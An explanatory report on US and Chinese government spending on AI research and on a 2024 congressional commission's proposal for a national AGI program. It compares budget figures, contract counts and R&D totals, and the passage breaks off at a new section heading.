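# Government funding for AI research in the United States and other countries, and whether a large public program could deliver artificial general intelligence

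## Public research money, AGI and the idea of a national program

Governments pay for part of the world's research on artificial intelligence (AI), mostly through grants to universities, work in government laboratories and contracts with companies. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises the US Congress, proposed a single national program aimed at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across all or nearly all cognitive tasks. This would be a crash program, in which a government spends very large sums to reach one technical goal in a few years. The usual models are the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, and Apollo, which put astronauts on the Moon.

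### How federal money reaches AI research

The United States has no single budget for AI research. Each year the president proposes spending in a budget request to Congress. Congress then passes appropriations, the laws that let agencies spend up to stated amounts. When an agency signs a grant or contract, it takes on an obligation, a legal commitment to pay, which it may pay over several years. A program can therefore have different figures for its request, appropriation and obligations in the same year, and an announcement of "new funding" may refer to any of them. Congress can also authorize a program, which establishes it in law and sets a spending ceiling, without appropriating the money. For example, Congress never appropriated much of the science funding that the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized.

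Several agencies then spend the money in different ways. The National Science Foundation makes grants, mainly to universities, after outside scientists have reviewed competing proposals. The Department of Energy owns 17 national laboratories, which house some of the world's largest scientific supercomputers. Contractors run most of these laboratories. The Defense Department pays for research in its own laboratories, in universities and in companies. Its best-known research agency, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), hires program managers for a few years at a time. They choose a hard technical problem, sign contracts with several teams to work on it, and stop funding the teams that fall behind. The National Institutes of Health fund medical research, including AI for reading scans or finding drugs, through grants and their own laboratories.

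A good deal of what governments spend on AI is not research. Research and development (R&D) creates new knowledge or new products, as when the National Science Foundation pays a professor to study why neural networks make mistakes. A purchase pays for something that already exists, such as Army licenses for a commercial chatbot, even an advanced one. Infrastructure spending pays for long-lived things such as data centers, chips and power lines. A supercomputer for an Energy Department laboratory is infrastructure, although researchers will use it. A crash program for AGI would need all three kinds of spending, so its total could look enormous beside existing research budgets, but the two would not be comparable.

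Headlines about government contracts often give the potential value, which is the most the contract could pay if the government used every option in it. The agency may have committed only a small fraction of that at signing.

### Training runs, FLOP and chips

Developers create an AI model in a training run, a continuous computation in which the model learns from data by adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. A large run uses many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Its size is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP (floating-point operations). In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026), an analyst on the Commission's staff, compares the largest runs of 2025. Grok 4, from the American company xAI, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 33 times as many as the 1.5 × 10²⁵ used for Qwen3-Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

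FLOP measure the work done. The capacity to do it is a matter of chips, and since chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, after the H100, a processor that the American company Nvidia launched in 2022. A newer chip that is twice as fast counts as two. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision common in training, but in practice it spends much of its time waiting for data. Suppose that it achieves 40% of its top speed. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would then need, for a run the size of Grok 4's,

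5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 145 days. The same cluster would get through a run the size of Qwen3-Max's in a little over four days. Arithmetic of this sort turns a target for a model into a demand for chips, and from there into a demand for money and electricity.

The belief that money can buy progress in AI rests largely on scaling laws, the empirical finding that models improve predictably as developers add parameters, data and computation. But Luong also reports that each further gain from size takes ever more computing, and that several advances in 2025 came from better methods rather than larger models. A program that only built a bigger cluster would be betting on size and not on better methods.

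### The 2024 recommendation

Congress created the Commission in October 2000, around the time it was opening trade with China, to monitor how that trade affected national security. Congressional leaders appoint its members. The Commission holds hearings and publishes an annual report, but it has no power to spend money or bind anyone. It has influence when legislators adopt its ideas. Commissioner Michael Kuiken, a former national security adviser to Senator Chuck Schumer, credited the Commission with the idea behind the BIOSECURE Act, a biotechnology bill, in an interview for ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*. He said the Commission looks at emerging and more distant issues, while Congress deals with each day's most pressing ones.

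The first recommendation in USCC's *2024 Report to Congress*, dated November 19, 2024, asks Congress to establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. All 12 commissioners voted to submit the report, which marks ten of its 32 recommendations as the most important. The Commission defined AGI as systems that are "as good as or better than human capabilities ..." and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that equaled an ordinary professional in every field could meet the first condition and still fall far short of the second. Competing definitions of AGI differ on much the same point.

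One of the two specific measures the Commission asked for was to give the executive branch broad authority, and the funding, to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. Congress normally appropriates money a year at a time, so a company that builds a data center for the government risks losing its customer before it recovers the cost of the building. A multiyear contract moves part of that risk to taxpayers.

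The other measure was a "DX" rating for items in what the Commission called the artificial intelligence ecosystem. Under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, a company that receives a rated order must, with few exceptions, accept it and fill it ahead of ordinary commercial orders. DX is the higher of the two ratings, so companies must fill DX orders before all others. If the defense secretary gave AI chips this rating, the project could take chips that a manufacturer had promised to a commercial cloud company. This conflicts somewhat with the first measure, because many of the companies whose orders would be delayed are ones the government would be hiring.

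The recommendation gives no cost or schedule. It names no agency to lead the program, apart from the defense secretary's role in the rating, and doesn't specify whether the government would own the resulting system or buy access to it. When Axios (2025) asked Kuiken, who had proposed the idea to his fellow commissioners, in February 2025 what the project would entail, he said it would have to work through contracts with AI companies and acknowledged, "We sort of left that to the executive branch". He noted that the Manhattan Project and Apollo had also relied on contracts with industry.

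### Early reception and the evidence for a race

The press reported the proposal widely and often simply repeated it. The Washington Times (2024) described a plan for AI that would surpass anything China had created. The Decoder's headline, *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, attributed the proposal to Congress, which had only received it as advice.

Critics objected from the first day that the Commission had shown very little evidence of a Chinese race to AGI. Its statement that the United States and China were "neck and neck", which The Decoder quoted, was about critical and emerging technologies in general, with the leader varying by technology. Other critics noted that the recommendations did not address the safety of the AI systems the program would build, though they included an inquiry into safety testing of consumer products imported from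 China.

Later evidence, some of it from the Commission's own staff, has mostly supported the first group of critics. Chinese policy documents use the term 通用人工智能, which is translated as either "general artificial intelligence" or "artificial general intelligence". According to Luong, it refers to broadly capable AI and does not imply equality with human intelligence, and the related policy favors uses such as raising factory productivity. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told a House committee in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers. Neither finding rules out a Chinese push for AGI. Official goals can change, companies may have aims that the state does not share, and Luong treats it as an open question whether China chose its approach or adapted to a shortage of advanced chips. But the Commission recommended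 a race to AGI, and the case that China is also racing toward it was weak in 2024 and has not become much stronger.

Kuiken's argument does not depend on such evidence. He told Axios that the United States should assume it could be surprised at any time by how advanced China is, and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to find out. This precautionary argument has some merit, since acting on a suspicion can be reasonable if being second would be disastrous and warning might come too late. But the same reasoning would support a crash program in almost any important technology, so it does not show that AGI deserves one more than the alternatives, or that a crash program would work. Asked about the danger that people could lose control of AGI, Kuiken said that he would rather the US government had it than the Chinese government, and that there were risks to confront along the way. His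 answer leaves open whether any owner could control the system.

### What happened to the idea

In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, made the same comparison when he spoke of "Manhattan Project 2" at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, a site that produced uranium for the first atomic bombs. His remark carried more weight than a commissioner's would have because his department runs the national laboratories. But it did not provide any funding, and it was about American leadership in AI broadly.

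The Commission did not publicly repeat the proposal the next year, and USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission’s 2025 Recommendations* (2025) contains no AGI program. The closest equivalent is a "Quantum First" goal for the United States to gain an advantage in quantum computing by 2030 in cryptography, drug discovery and materials science. The reasoning is similar to Kuiken's on AGI, as the Commission "presumes" that China is racing to build quantum computers that can break codes and is probably concealing its most advanced work. The press treated the quantum goal as the main recommendation, as in Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025).

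The AGI program disappeared from the Commission's public advice in 2025, but the commissioners may not have given it up. Number 8 on the 2025 list is a single sentence that refers Congress to a classified annex for a recommendation on "advanced technology competition" with China. On the Commission's website, USCC's *Recommendations* lists this item second among the ten most important. It may concern AGI, quantum computing or something else.

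By 2026 the Commission had turned its attention to data, chips and the spread of Chinese models. *US advisory body says China's data dominance gives it AI advantage* (Chen, 2026), a Reuters story from August, reported the Commission's view that China treats data as a strategic national asset and could gain an edge in AI from it. Kuiken, who had proposed the AGI program and was by then the Commission's vice chair, now called a national data strategy "our most important recommendation", according to *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (观察者网, 2026), the Shanghai news site Guancha's account of the Reuters story.

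USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on November 18, has one chapter on how China turns data into assets and another on its effort to control every layer of AI technology, from silicon wafers to finished models. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) summarizes the report's 30 recommendations in Chinese and mentions no AGI program, only more limited AI measures. Chinese open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, would need an independent security assessment before use in critical infrastructure or with sensitive personal data. Companies exporting advanced AI chips to China would have to certify that the sales do not use up manufacturing capacity the United States needs.

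### Where AI stands in December 2026

Private companies lead the field. The most capable models on the market come from the American firms Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, which are some months behind, come from Chinese companies. The leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. No government has built a model of this class, and public research budgets were never meant to match what private companies spend. Luong cites an estimate of at least $350 billion in AI capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips) by Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google in 2025 alone. By August 2026, Congress also faced the question of whether the government should own part of these companies, which is the subject of the Congressional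 Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

A national program would therefore start in a field that private firms already occupy, unlike the Manhattan Project in 1942. Judging the proposal requires knowing who now spends how much on AI research in the United States and elsewhere, whether a public program could deliver AGI sooner or more reliably than the companies will on their own, and who would control the AGI if it did.

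## Counting what the US government spends on AI research

Published figures for US government spending on AI range from less than $3 billion to more than $90 billion. The low figures cover research that agencies report themselves. The highest is the most that a set of contracts could pay, largely for software and services. The research figure is the main one needed to assess a national AGI program, because it shows what research the government already funds and which agencies have experience running it. But the other figures appear in the same debates, often without an explanation of what they measure, so it helps to know how they were calculated.

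### Totals that agencies report

The longest-running count comes from the federal Networking and Information Technology Research and Development program (NITRD), which coordinates computing research across the government. Agencies sort their research spending into 12 areas, including AI. Spending in the AI area counts as "core" AI, such as work on machine learning methods or computer vision. NITRD then adds a "crosscut", the part of spending in the other 11 areas that also advances AI. For example, an agency that develops robots reports all of the project's spending under robotics and then estimates how much of it is for AI research.

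The figures are for fiscal years, which begin on October 1 of the previous calendar year, and show budget authority, the amount agencies may legally commit. The first count, for the fiscal 2020 request, was $973.5 million, according to Federal Budget IQ (2019), a budget research service. NITRD's *AI R&D Investments Dashboard* lists a 2021 request of $1.5 billion, 34.4% more than Congress had enacted for 2020, which implies that the enacted 2020 amount was about $1.1 billion. NITRD reported $2.91 billion for fiscal 2022.

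The newest figures come from the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), which the White House published in May. The 2023 column comes from an earlier edition, the council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024). All amounts are in millions of dollars and combine core and crosscut spending, including supplemental funds.

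| Agency | 2023 actual | 2024 actual | 2025 estimate | 2026 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health | 1,072 | 1,270 | 1,265 | 748 |
| National Science Foundation | 798 | 825 | 890 | 517 |
| Energy Department, including nuclear weapons laboratories | 216 | 468 | 646 | 531 |
| Defense Department, without DARPA | 326 | 483 | 531 | 394 |
| DARPA | 335 | 322 | 324 | 242 |
| All others | 461 | 543 | 536 | 391 |
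| Total | 3,207 | 3,911 | 4,191 | 2,823 |

The National Institutes of Health rank as the largest funder every year, but that ranking depends heavily on estimates. Of their $1.26 billion for 2025, $976 million is crosscut, and more than half of the crosscut comes from research on managing large datasets. The AI part of that data research is 30.5% in all three years of the 2024 edition and 40.3% in all three years of the 2026 edition. The Institutes evidently apply a fixed share instead of counting projects, and seem to have raised it between editions. For fiscal 2024, which both editions cover, the reported total for data research hardly changed, from $1.31 billion to $1.33 billion, but the AI part rose from $400 million to $535 million.

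Changes like this make the growth in federal AI research look steeper than it was. In November 2024 the Council put the total for fiscal 2024 at $2.98 billion, plus $36 million in supplemental funds. By May 2026 the figure for that year was $3.91 billion. Some of the extra $900 million is probably real, since the Council notes that agencies tend to fund more than they planned in high-priority fields as more proposals arrive. Some of it is reclassification, and the tables aren't detailed enough to separate the two.

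This also affects how to read the drop in the last column. The 2026 request is a third below the 2025 estimate, but only 15% below the 2025 request of $3.32 billion. Comparing the two requests is fairer, because final amounts tend to exceed requests. However, the 2026 request seems to use the broader classification, which would make the cut look smaller than it was. The president therefore probably proposed a cut of between 15% and a third.

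### What the agency totals leave out

NITRD describes this total as "nondefense" on its website, which was accurate at first. Federal Budget IQ noted in 2019 that defense agencies did not release details of their AI budgets, and that Michael Kratsios, then the government's chief technology officer, put defense AI spending at nearly $1 billion. Later tables include DARPA and the research organizations of the Army, Navy and Air Force. These defense agencies accounted for about $855 million in 2025, a fifth of the total, so part of the growth since 2020 probably comes from counting more agencies. Civilian AI research was about $3.3 billion in 2025, and the president requested $2.2 billion for 2026.

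Even so, the totals omit most defense work on AI. They exclude classified programs, as Federal Budget IQ's *Federal AI and IT Research and Development Spending Analysis* points out, and they also seem to exclude much unclassified development. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, part of the Office of the Secretary of Defense, has a budget line for demonstrating and validating new systems. That line alone received $274.9 million in fiscal 2023, according to HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO)*, a commercial copy of Pentagon budget data. NITRD's tables list $25.6 million of AI research for the entire Office of the Secretary that year. In 2024 Congress enacted $615 million for the same line, more than NITRD reports for all defense AI research outside DARPA.

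The two sources probably differ because they use different definitions of research. The Pentagon's research and development account covers everything from basic science to tests of nearly finished weapons. Demonstration and validation, in the middle of that range, involves building a prototype and testing it under realistic conditions. The National Science Foundation would not fund much of that work as research. The distinction matters less for a crash program, because building AGI would require a lot of engineering, and the Pentagon has more experience funding engineering than the science agencies do.

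### The fiscal 2027 defense request

The Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, groups much of its AI funding under broad themes that mix research with equipment. Its total budget request for fiscal 2027 is $1.5 trillion. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that $1.15 trillion of this would come through yearly appropriations and $350 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by a simple majority. Officials call the $350 billion mandatory funding.

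The largest sum with AI in its name is the $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control that MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, found in the request. Joint command and control means the networks, such as the Maven Smart System, that carry data from sensors to commanders across the armed services. That sum includes $46 billion for a multiyear effort to build what the department calls a "sovereign AI arsenal".

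The $46 billion is 11 times NITRD's total for fiscal 2025 and large enough for the sort of program the USCC proposed, but little about it points to research. Defence Blog, a military news site, identified a new $4.2 billion line for Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure, a program that had no money in 2025 or 2026. The line is in the procurement budget, which pays for equipment, and covers less than a tenth of the $46 billion. The rest is presumably in other accounts or later years. The program's name suggests computing capacity that the military would own. Such capacity could one day train a very large model, but the request does not list AGI as a goal.

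Two other sums in the request are often counted as AI research. DefenseScoop quoted the acting comptroller, Jules Hurst, on the first, $53.6 billion for "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics" (contested logistics means supplying forces while an enemy attacks the supply lines). Drones need AI to fly themselves, but most of the cost of a drone fleet is buying and running it. The Department of War's *DoW FY2027 Mandatory Funding Overview* lists the second, $102.5 billion for "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy". That category may well include much of the money for drones and the AI arsenal, so adding all three would probably count some dollars twice.

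Research itself is a smaller item. MeriTalk lists $25.7 billion for science and technology in all fields, with a focus on hypersonic defense, batteries and nuclear energy. When the White House sent the request to Congress in April 2026, MeriTalk reported that Pentagon research and development funding would decline while the overall defense budget grew by 44%. Even the headline figure for defense research needs care, because AIP's *FY2027 Department of Defense* (2026), a budget tracker from the American Institute of Physics, includes research money from the Defense Health Program and from the program that destroys chemical weapons.

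All of this depends on Congress, and the AI money more than most. In September, the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed AI among the priorities for which the department wanted mandatory funds, along with drones and the Golden Dome missile defense system. The $4.2 billion infrastructure line consists entirely of mandatory funds, so it would get nothing if Congress passed no reconciliation bill for defense, unless legislators found the money elsewhere.

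### Searches of contracts and grants

Some researchers instead search the government's award records for AI. This picks up purchases and agencies that NITRD misses, and it shows what agencies have actually signed. The best-known example is *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* by Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), which the Brookings Institution published in May. They searched a database from the company Leadership Connect for every new federal contract with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in its description. It was their third such search, and the three do not overlap.

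| Period of contracts | Number | Obligated | Potential value |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 to January 2022 | 472 | $261 million | $355 million |
| January 2022 to September 2023 | 489 | $675 million | $4.6 billion |
| September 2023 to March 2026 | 1,743 | $7.2 billion | $91.8 billion |

Denford and colleagues call the last group the 2026 budget, but it covers about two and a half years. Obligations therefore rose from roughly $400 million a year in the previous period to around $2.9 billion a year. That is a sevenfold increase, compared with more than tenfold in the raw totals.

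Potential value grew much faster than obligations. The government had committed 74 cents for every dollar of potential value in the first period, but only 8 cents in the last. This is because most of the potential value now comes from contracts that set terms and a spending ceiling, with prices agreed separately for each order. An agency can sign such a contract without knowing how much it will buy. In June 2025, for example, the Defense Department signed an agreement with OpenAI for up to $200 million and obligated about $2 million at the start.

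The Defense Department signed 1,319 of the 1,743 contracts and has $90.7 billion of the potential value, or 98.9%. The Department of Health and Human Services comes next with 134 contracts and $138 million, followed by NASA with 71 contracts and $45 million. This is where the claim that defense receives nearly all federal AI money comes from. It holds for the ceilings of contracts that mention AI. It does not hold for research, because the search left out the grants through which the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health fund most of their research. Defense has about a fifth of the research in NITRD's count, and the true share is higher by however much defense work NITRD misses. (What a large defense share would imply for control of an AGI program is a separate matter.)

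The contracts also appear to be mostly for purchases rather than research. Two industry categories, "information" and "professional, scientific and technical services", account for 98% of the money. Dawson, Denford and Desouza's *Federal AI Spending in 2026* names Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC among the firms that now dominate total contract value. Most of these sell software, consulting or systems integration. More of the contracts now have a firm fixed price, which suits jobs where both sides know what the contractor will deliver, and in research they usually don't. Some of the money does fund research, since MITRE runs research centers for the government and the services category includes research firms, but the study does not count it separately.

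A few of the smaller numbers in the Brookings study are inconsistent. It lists 657 Defense Department contracts in the second period, but only 489 for the whole group. It also reports that the potential value of defense contracts grew 1,605%, from $4.3 billion to $90.7 billion, which is actually an increase of about 2,000%. These errors don't affect the main totals, but it is safer not to use the growth percentages.

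A more basic weakness of the keyword method is that it leaves out a contract for targeting software if the description does not mention AI, but counts a large computing contract in full if AI is one item among many. Searching by name is also about to get harder, because in September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", as Giella (2026) reported for Newsweek in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The next search for "AI" could show a fall in contracts when there was none. NITRD has already relabeled its own count "SI R&D", for super intelligence. The research is the same, and the new label is not evidence that agencies have started to build systems that surpass people.

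Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which also counts grants, found that the government committed about $20.5 billion to AI-related awards from 2013 to 2024, of which $15.9 billion was grants. For 2024 alone, it counted $5.05 billion in grants, $0.69 billion in contracts and $0.12 billion in other transaction agreements, which are flexible deals outside the usual procurement rules. The total of nearly $5.9 billion is about 50% more than NITRD's figure for fiscal 2024. One plausible explanation is that the search counts the full value of a biology grant that uses machine learning, while the agency would report only part of it as AI research.

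For contracts, Stanford's count is the lower one, at $0.69 billion in 2024 compared with Brookings's average of $2.9 billion a year. The Stanford team counted only commitments made after AI first appeared in an award. Its count also stopped at 2024, so rapid growth in 2025 and early 2026 may explain some of the difference. Both numbers are best read as approximate.

In the Stanford data, the federal government made more than 22,000 AI grants. The median grant was $304,000, enough to fund a professor and a few students for several years. Grants of this size are a good way to explore many ideas cheaply, but they give the science agencies little practice in funding one enormous project.

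### The Genesis Mission

The headline sum in a program announcement can mix new money, old money and contributions other than money. The Genesis Mission is the most important recent case, and the closest thing the United States has to a national AI project.

Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The order compares the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, and it put the Energy Department in charge of building the American Science and Security Platform. According to CIO Dive, a technology news site, the platform combines high-performance computing, tools for building AI models, secure access to federal datasets and tools for running experiments with AI. A materials scientist might train a model on decades of laboratory results and use it to identify promising new alloys. A robotic laboratory would then make and test the best candidates, and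 the results would go back into the model for the next round.

The 17 national laboratories supply most of the computers and scientific instruments. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, among them Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. By July 2026 more than 15 other federal agencies had joined or were about to. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists 18 challenges for them to work on. Among other things, the Energy Department will use its supercomputers to train models on hundreds of rare types of childhood cancer, NASA will search 150 petabytes of data from telescopes and spacecraft, and the nuclear weapons agency will speed up the design and certification of weapon components.

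The mission's stated aim is to double America's research and development output, and nothing in its design commits it to building AGI. A government could pursue all 18 challenges with specialized models, or with general models rented from companies, without training a frontier model itself. One could argue that AGI would be the quickest way to double scientific output, and the mission's laboratories, data and computers would be useful to an AGI program.

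The order provided no money. The Energy Department's first large announcement was $320 million in December 2025, which included work on an "American Science Cloud" that gives researchers access to computing and data. Congress had already provided $150 million for a science cloud in a law that Trump signed on July 4, 2025, almost five months before the order (Almeida, 2026, *$150M DOE Science Cloud Anchors New Federal AI Push*). If the $320 million included all of that money, Congress had provided nearly half of the total before the mission existed.

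In 2026 the department offered another $293 million, this time through a competition among research teams. It had selected 278 projects by the July announcement. If those projects split the full amount, the average project will receive a little over $1 million, about three times the median AI grant in the Stanford data and a tiny fraction of what a frontier training run costs.

The figure of "more than $5 billion" followed in July. The White House calls it federal commitments and promised separate announcements on industry and philanthropy, so the figure should not include what companies give. The White House did not say how much of the money was new, over how many years agencies would spend it, or whether the total included the earlier $320 million and $293 million. Agencies are contributing datasets and research facilities as well as awards, and it is unclear whether anyone put a dollar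 value on the datasets and facilities.

The agencies in NITRD's count had a total of $4.2 billion for AI research in fiscal 2025, and the president asked for $2.8 billion for 2026. If the figure of more than $5 billion were all additional AI research in a single year, it would have more than doubled the federal total, and the increase would be easy to see in the budget. The figure much more likely covers several years, or includes existing research and facilities that agencies have now placed under the mission's name.

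One way to tell new money from relabeled money is to check which law appropriated it and when. Money from a law that Congress passed before November 2025 was not new to the mission, even if it was announced as new. By this test, the science cloud's $150 million is relabeled money, and the $5 billion cannot be classified until agencies publish the appropriations behind it. Relabeling doesn't increase the total that the government spends on AI research, but it can still be useful, since a laboratory may get more done by moving existing staff and computers onto a shared goal.

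### Science cuts and the $32 billion target

While it was promoting Genesis, the administration asked Congress to shrink the agencies that do the research. Its fiscal 2026 request would have cut the National Science Foundation's computing research, as counted by NITRD, by 57%, from $1.96 billion to $836 million. The request shielded AI research by comparison, but would still have cut it by 42%, from $890 million to $517 million. Core AI would have lost a quarter of its funding, and the crosscut more than two-thirds. NSF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of the same budget request, described the foundation as "uniquely positioned" to play a pivotal role in expanding the frontiers of AI.

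Cutting other sciences so sharply would probably hurt AI. Much of the crosscut pays for the robotics, computing and data research that AI draws on. Genesis also depends on scientists in other fields who have problems to solve and data to share.

Congress rejected most of the proposed cuts. For fiscal 2026 it gave the foundation $8.75 billion, where the president had asked for $3.9 billion. The last column of NITRD's table is therefore a poor guide to what agencies received in 2026, and the Council warns that the numbers may not match final spending. The administration's fiscal 2027 request again proposed cuts to science, but after what happened in 2026, it is better evidence of the president's priorities than of what agencies will receive.

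In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an independent body created by Congress and chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, recommended doubling federal spending on nondefense AI research every year, from $2 billion in fiscal 2022 to $32 billion in fiscal 2026. In May 2024 a bipartisan group of four senators led by Chuck Schumer endorsed the $32 billion figure.

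SCSP (2024), a think tank that Schmidt founded to continue the commission's work, argued for such public investment. In its view, the country that leads in AI will gain a lasting advantage in inventing and adopting other technologies, and future forms of AI will require large resources in energy, computing and microelectronics as well as research. It also observed that well-funded American companies already dominate the market. This may mean that universities need public money to keep up, or that the government need not pay for what companies are doing anyway.

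Congress never came close to the commission's funding schedule. Civilian AI research received about $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025, when the commission had wanted $16 billion. The president's request for 2026 was $2.2 billion, 7% of the commission's $32 billion target. The administration is now willing to request sums on that scale, since its fiscal 2027 request for the military's AI arsenal exceeds $32 billion. But that money would pay for military AI systems and infrastructure over several years, whereas the commission wanted annual funding for civilian research.

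### Which figure answers which question

None of these counts has a category for AGI. NITRD's core figure includes research on learning, planning and reasoning that could contribute to AGI, but also medical and agricultural AI that has little to do with it. A program aimed at AGI would need its own budget line before anyone could track its cost.

| Figure | What it covers | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
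| $4.2 billion, fiscal 2025 | Unclassified AI research that agencies report, including some defense research (National Science and Technology Council) | How much does the government spend on AI research in a year? |
| $3.3 billion, fiscal 2025 | The same count without the Defense Department and DARPA | How much of that is civilian? |
| $2.8 billion, fiscal 2026 | The same count as the $4.2 billion, but a request | What did the president propose, before Congress acted? |
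| $5.9 billion, 2024 | Grants, contracts and other agreements related to AI (Stanford HAI) | How much did agencies commit to outside researchers and vendors for work that involves AI? |
| $7.2 billion, September 2023 to March 2026 | Obligations on contracts that mention AI (Denford and colleagues) | How much has the government committed to contractors, mostly for purchases? |
| $91.8 billion, same contracts | Potential value | What is the most those contracts could pay? |
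| $58.5 billion, fiscal 2027 | Defense request for AI and joint command and control, including $46 billion for a multiyear AI arsenal (MeriTalk) | How much does the Pentagon want for military AI, mostly outside research? |
| More than $5 billion, no stated period | Federal commitments to the Genesis Mission, with no statement of how much is new money (White House) | How large does the administration say its AI-for-science effort is? |
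| $32 billion a year by fiscal 2026 | The 2021 commission's target for nondefense AI research | How much did leading advocates want the government to spend? |

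## Comparing the United States with China

China does not publish a figure for government spending on AI research, as NITRD does for the United States. Comparing the two countries therefore requires starting with spending on research and development in all fields, working out how much of it each government funds, and then estimating how much of that goes to AI. Each step adds uncertainty, so the final estimate has a wide range.

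### Total R&D and the choice of exchange rate

In March, the OECD (2026), an organization of mostly rich countries, reported that American and Chinese R&D spending had each reached $1 trillion in 2024. The totals include public and private money and convert yuan at purchasing power parity (PPP), which adjusts for what money buys in each country. The AAU, an American university association, quotes more exact figures of $1.028 trillion for China and $1.009 trillion for the United States. In May, ITIF, a Washington think tank that wants more federal research funding, said the same data confirmed that China had pulled ahead. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, used PPP rates from 2015 and called the result a near-tie.

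At market exchange rates there is no tie. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Communiqué on National Expenditures on Science and Technology in 2024* (2025) puts the country's R&D at 3,632.68 billion yuan. The average exchange rate in the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026) implies that a dollar cost about 7.12 yuan in 2024. Dividing the first number by the second gives $510 billion, half the American total. The same yuan look very different at other rates:

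| Yuan per dollar | Kind of rate | China's R&D in 2024 | Share of the US total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.12 | Market average for 2024 | $510 billion | 51% |
| 4.00 | PPP for 2020 | $908 billion | 90% |
| 3.53 | PPP for 2024, as implied by the OECD totals | $1,028 billion | 102% |

The two countries would be exactly level at 3.60 yuan per dollar. China's lead therefore depends on a PPP estimate being right to within about 2%, and the OECD warns that statisticians designed these rates for whole economies, not for research, and may revise them significantly. (Its explanatory note also gives the market rate as 6 yuan, but its own finding that China spends about 50% as much as the United States at market rates only works at around 7.)

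Neither the market exchange rate nor purchasing power parity (PPP) is right for AI, because a laboratory buys both people and chips. *Competing with China's Public R&D Model*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an estimate that $100,000 of R&D spending employs 2.3 researchers at a Chinese firm, more than double the American number. But a Chinese laboratory pays at least as many dollars for an imported chip as an American laboratory does, so PPP applies less to a program that spends more of its budget on chips. Suppose a Chinese laboratory spends 100 million yuan, half on salaries and half on imported chips. Its budget is worth $14 million at the market rate and $28 million at PPP. Converting the salaries at PPP and the chips at the market rate gives $21 million, which is probably closer to the truth.

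R&D intensity, the ratio of R&D to gross domestic product, requires no currency conversion. According to ITIF, it was 2.7% in China and 3.4% in the United States in 2024. The American figure had fallen from 3.5% in 2022, while China's has been rising for two decades. China's science minister put the 2025 figure at 2.8%, or more than 3.92 trillion yuan, according to *China hits record R&D spending, unveils innovation push through 2030* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua. Xinhua converted that to $569 billion, but at the average exchange rate for 2025 it would be about $549 billion. The choice of period for the exchange rate therefore changes the total by about $20 billion, nearly five times what US agencies report for AI research in a year.

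### What the two governments pay for

Companies fund most R&D in both countries. In the United States, they funded 75% of it in 2024 and the federal government funded 19%, or about $189 billion, according to the National Science Board's *Science and Engineering Indicators 2026* (2026). In China, the government funded 17.77% in 2022, according to Caixin Global (2025). If that share was the same in 2024, China's central and local governments funded about 645 billion yuan of R&D. That is $91 billion at the market exchange rate, about half the US federal amount, or $183 billion at purchasing power parity, nearly the same as the US federal amount.

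Two other official figures make Chinese government research funding look larger than this. One is "fiscal expenditure on science and technology", which was 1,262.92 billion yuan in 2024, two-thirds of it spent by local governments. That is about twice the government's estimated R&D funding, because it also covers things such as administration and science education. Converted at purchasing power parity (PPP), it is almost twice US federal R&D spending, but the US figure covers only R&D.

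CSIS found that the research China's government carried out in its own institutes in 2023 was more than one and a half times as large as the US government's. This comparison leaves out research that governments fund but others perform. The US government funds 19% of the nation's R&D but performs only 8%, because it sends much of its money to universities and companies.

On the other hand, the Chinese government's share understates the state's influence. State-owned companies count as enterprises in these statistics, so research at China Mobile, a state telecom carrier, is classed as business R&D even if officials asked for it.

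The American government's share is even smaller in AI. US companies spent $65 billion on AI R&D in 2023, according to the National Science Board, about 20 times what federal agencies reported for that fiscal year. No comparable number exists for Chinese companies, but CSIS notes that private firms, including DeepSeek, have also made the most significant frontier advances in China. Public money matters more in basic research. Luong (2024) told the Commission that the Chinese government funds most of the country's basic AI research.

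### The early estimates of AI research spending

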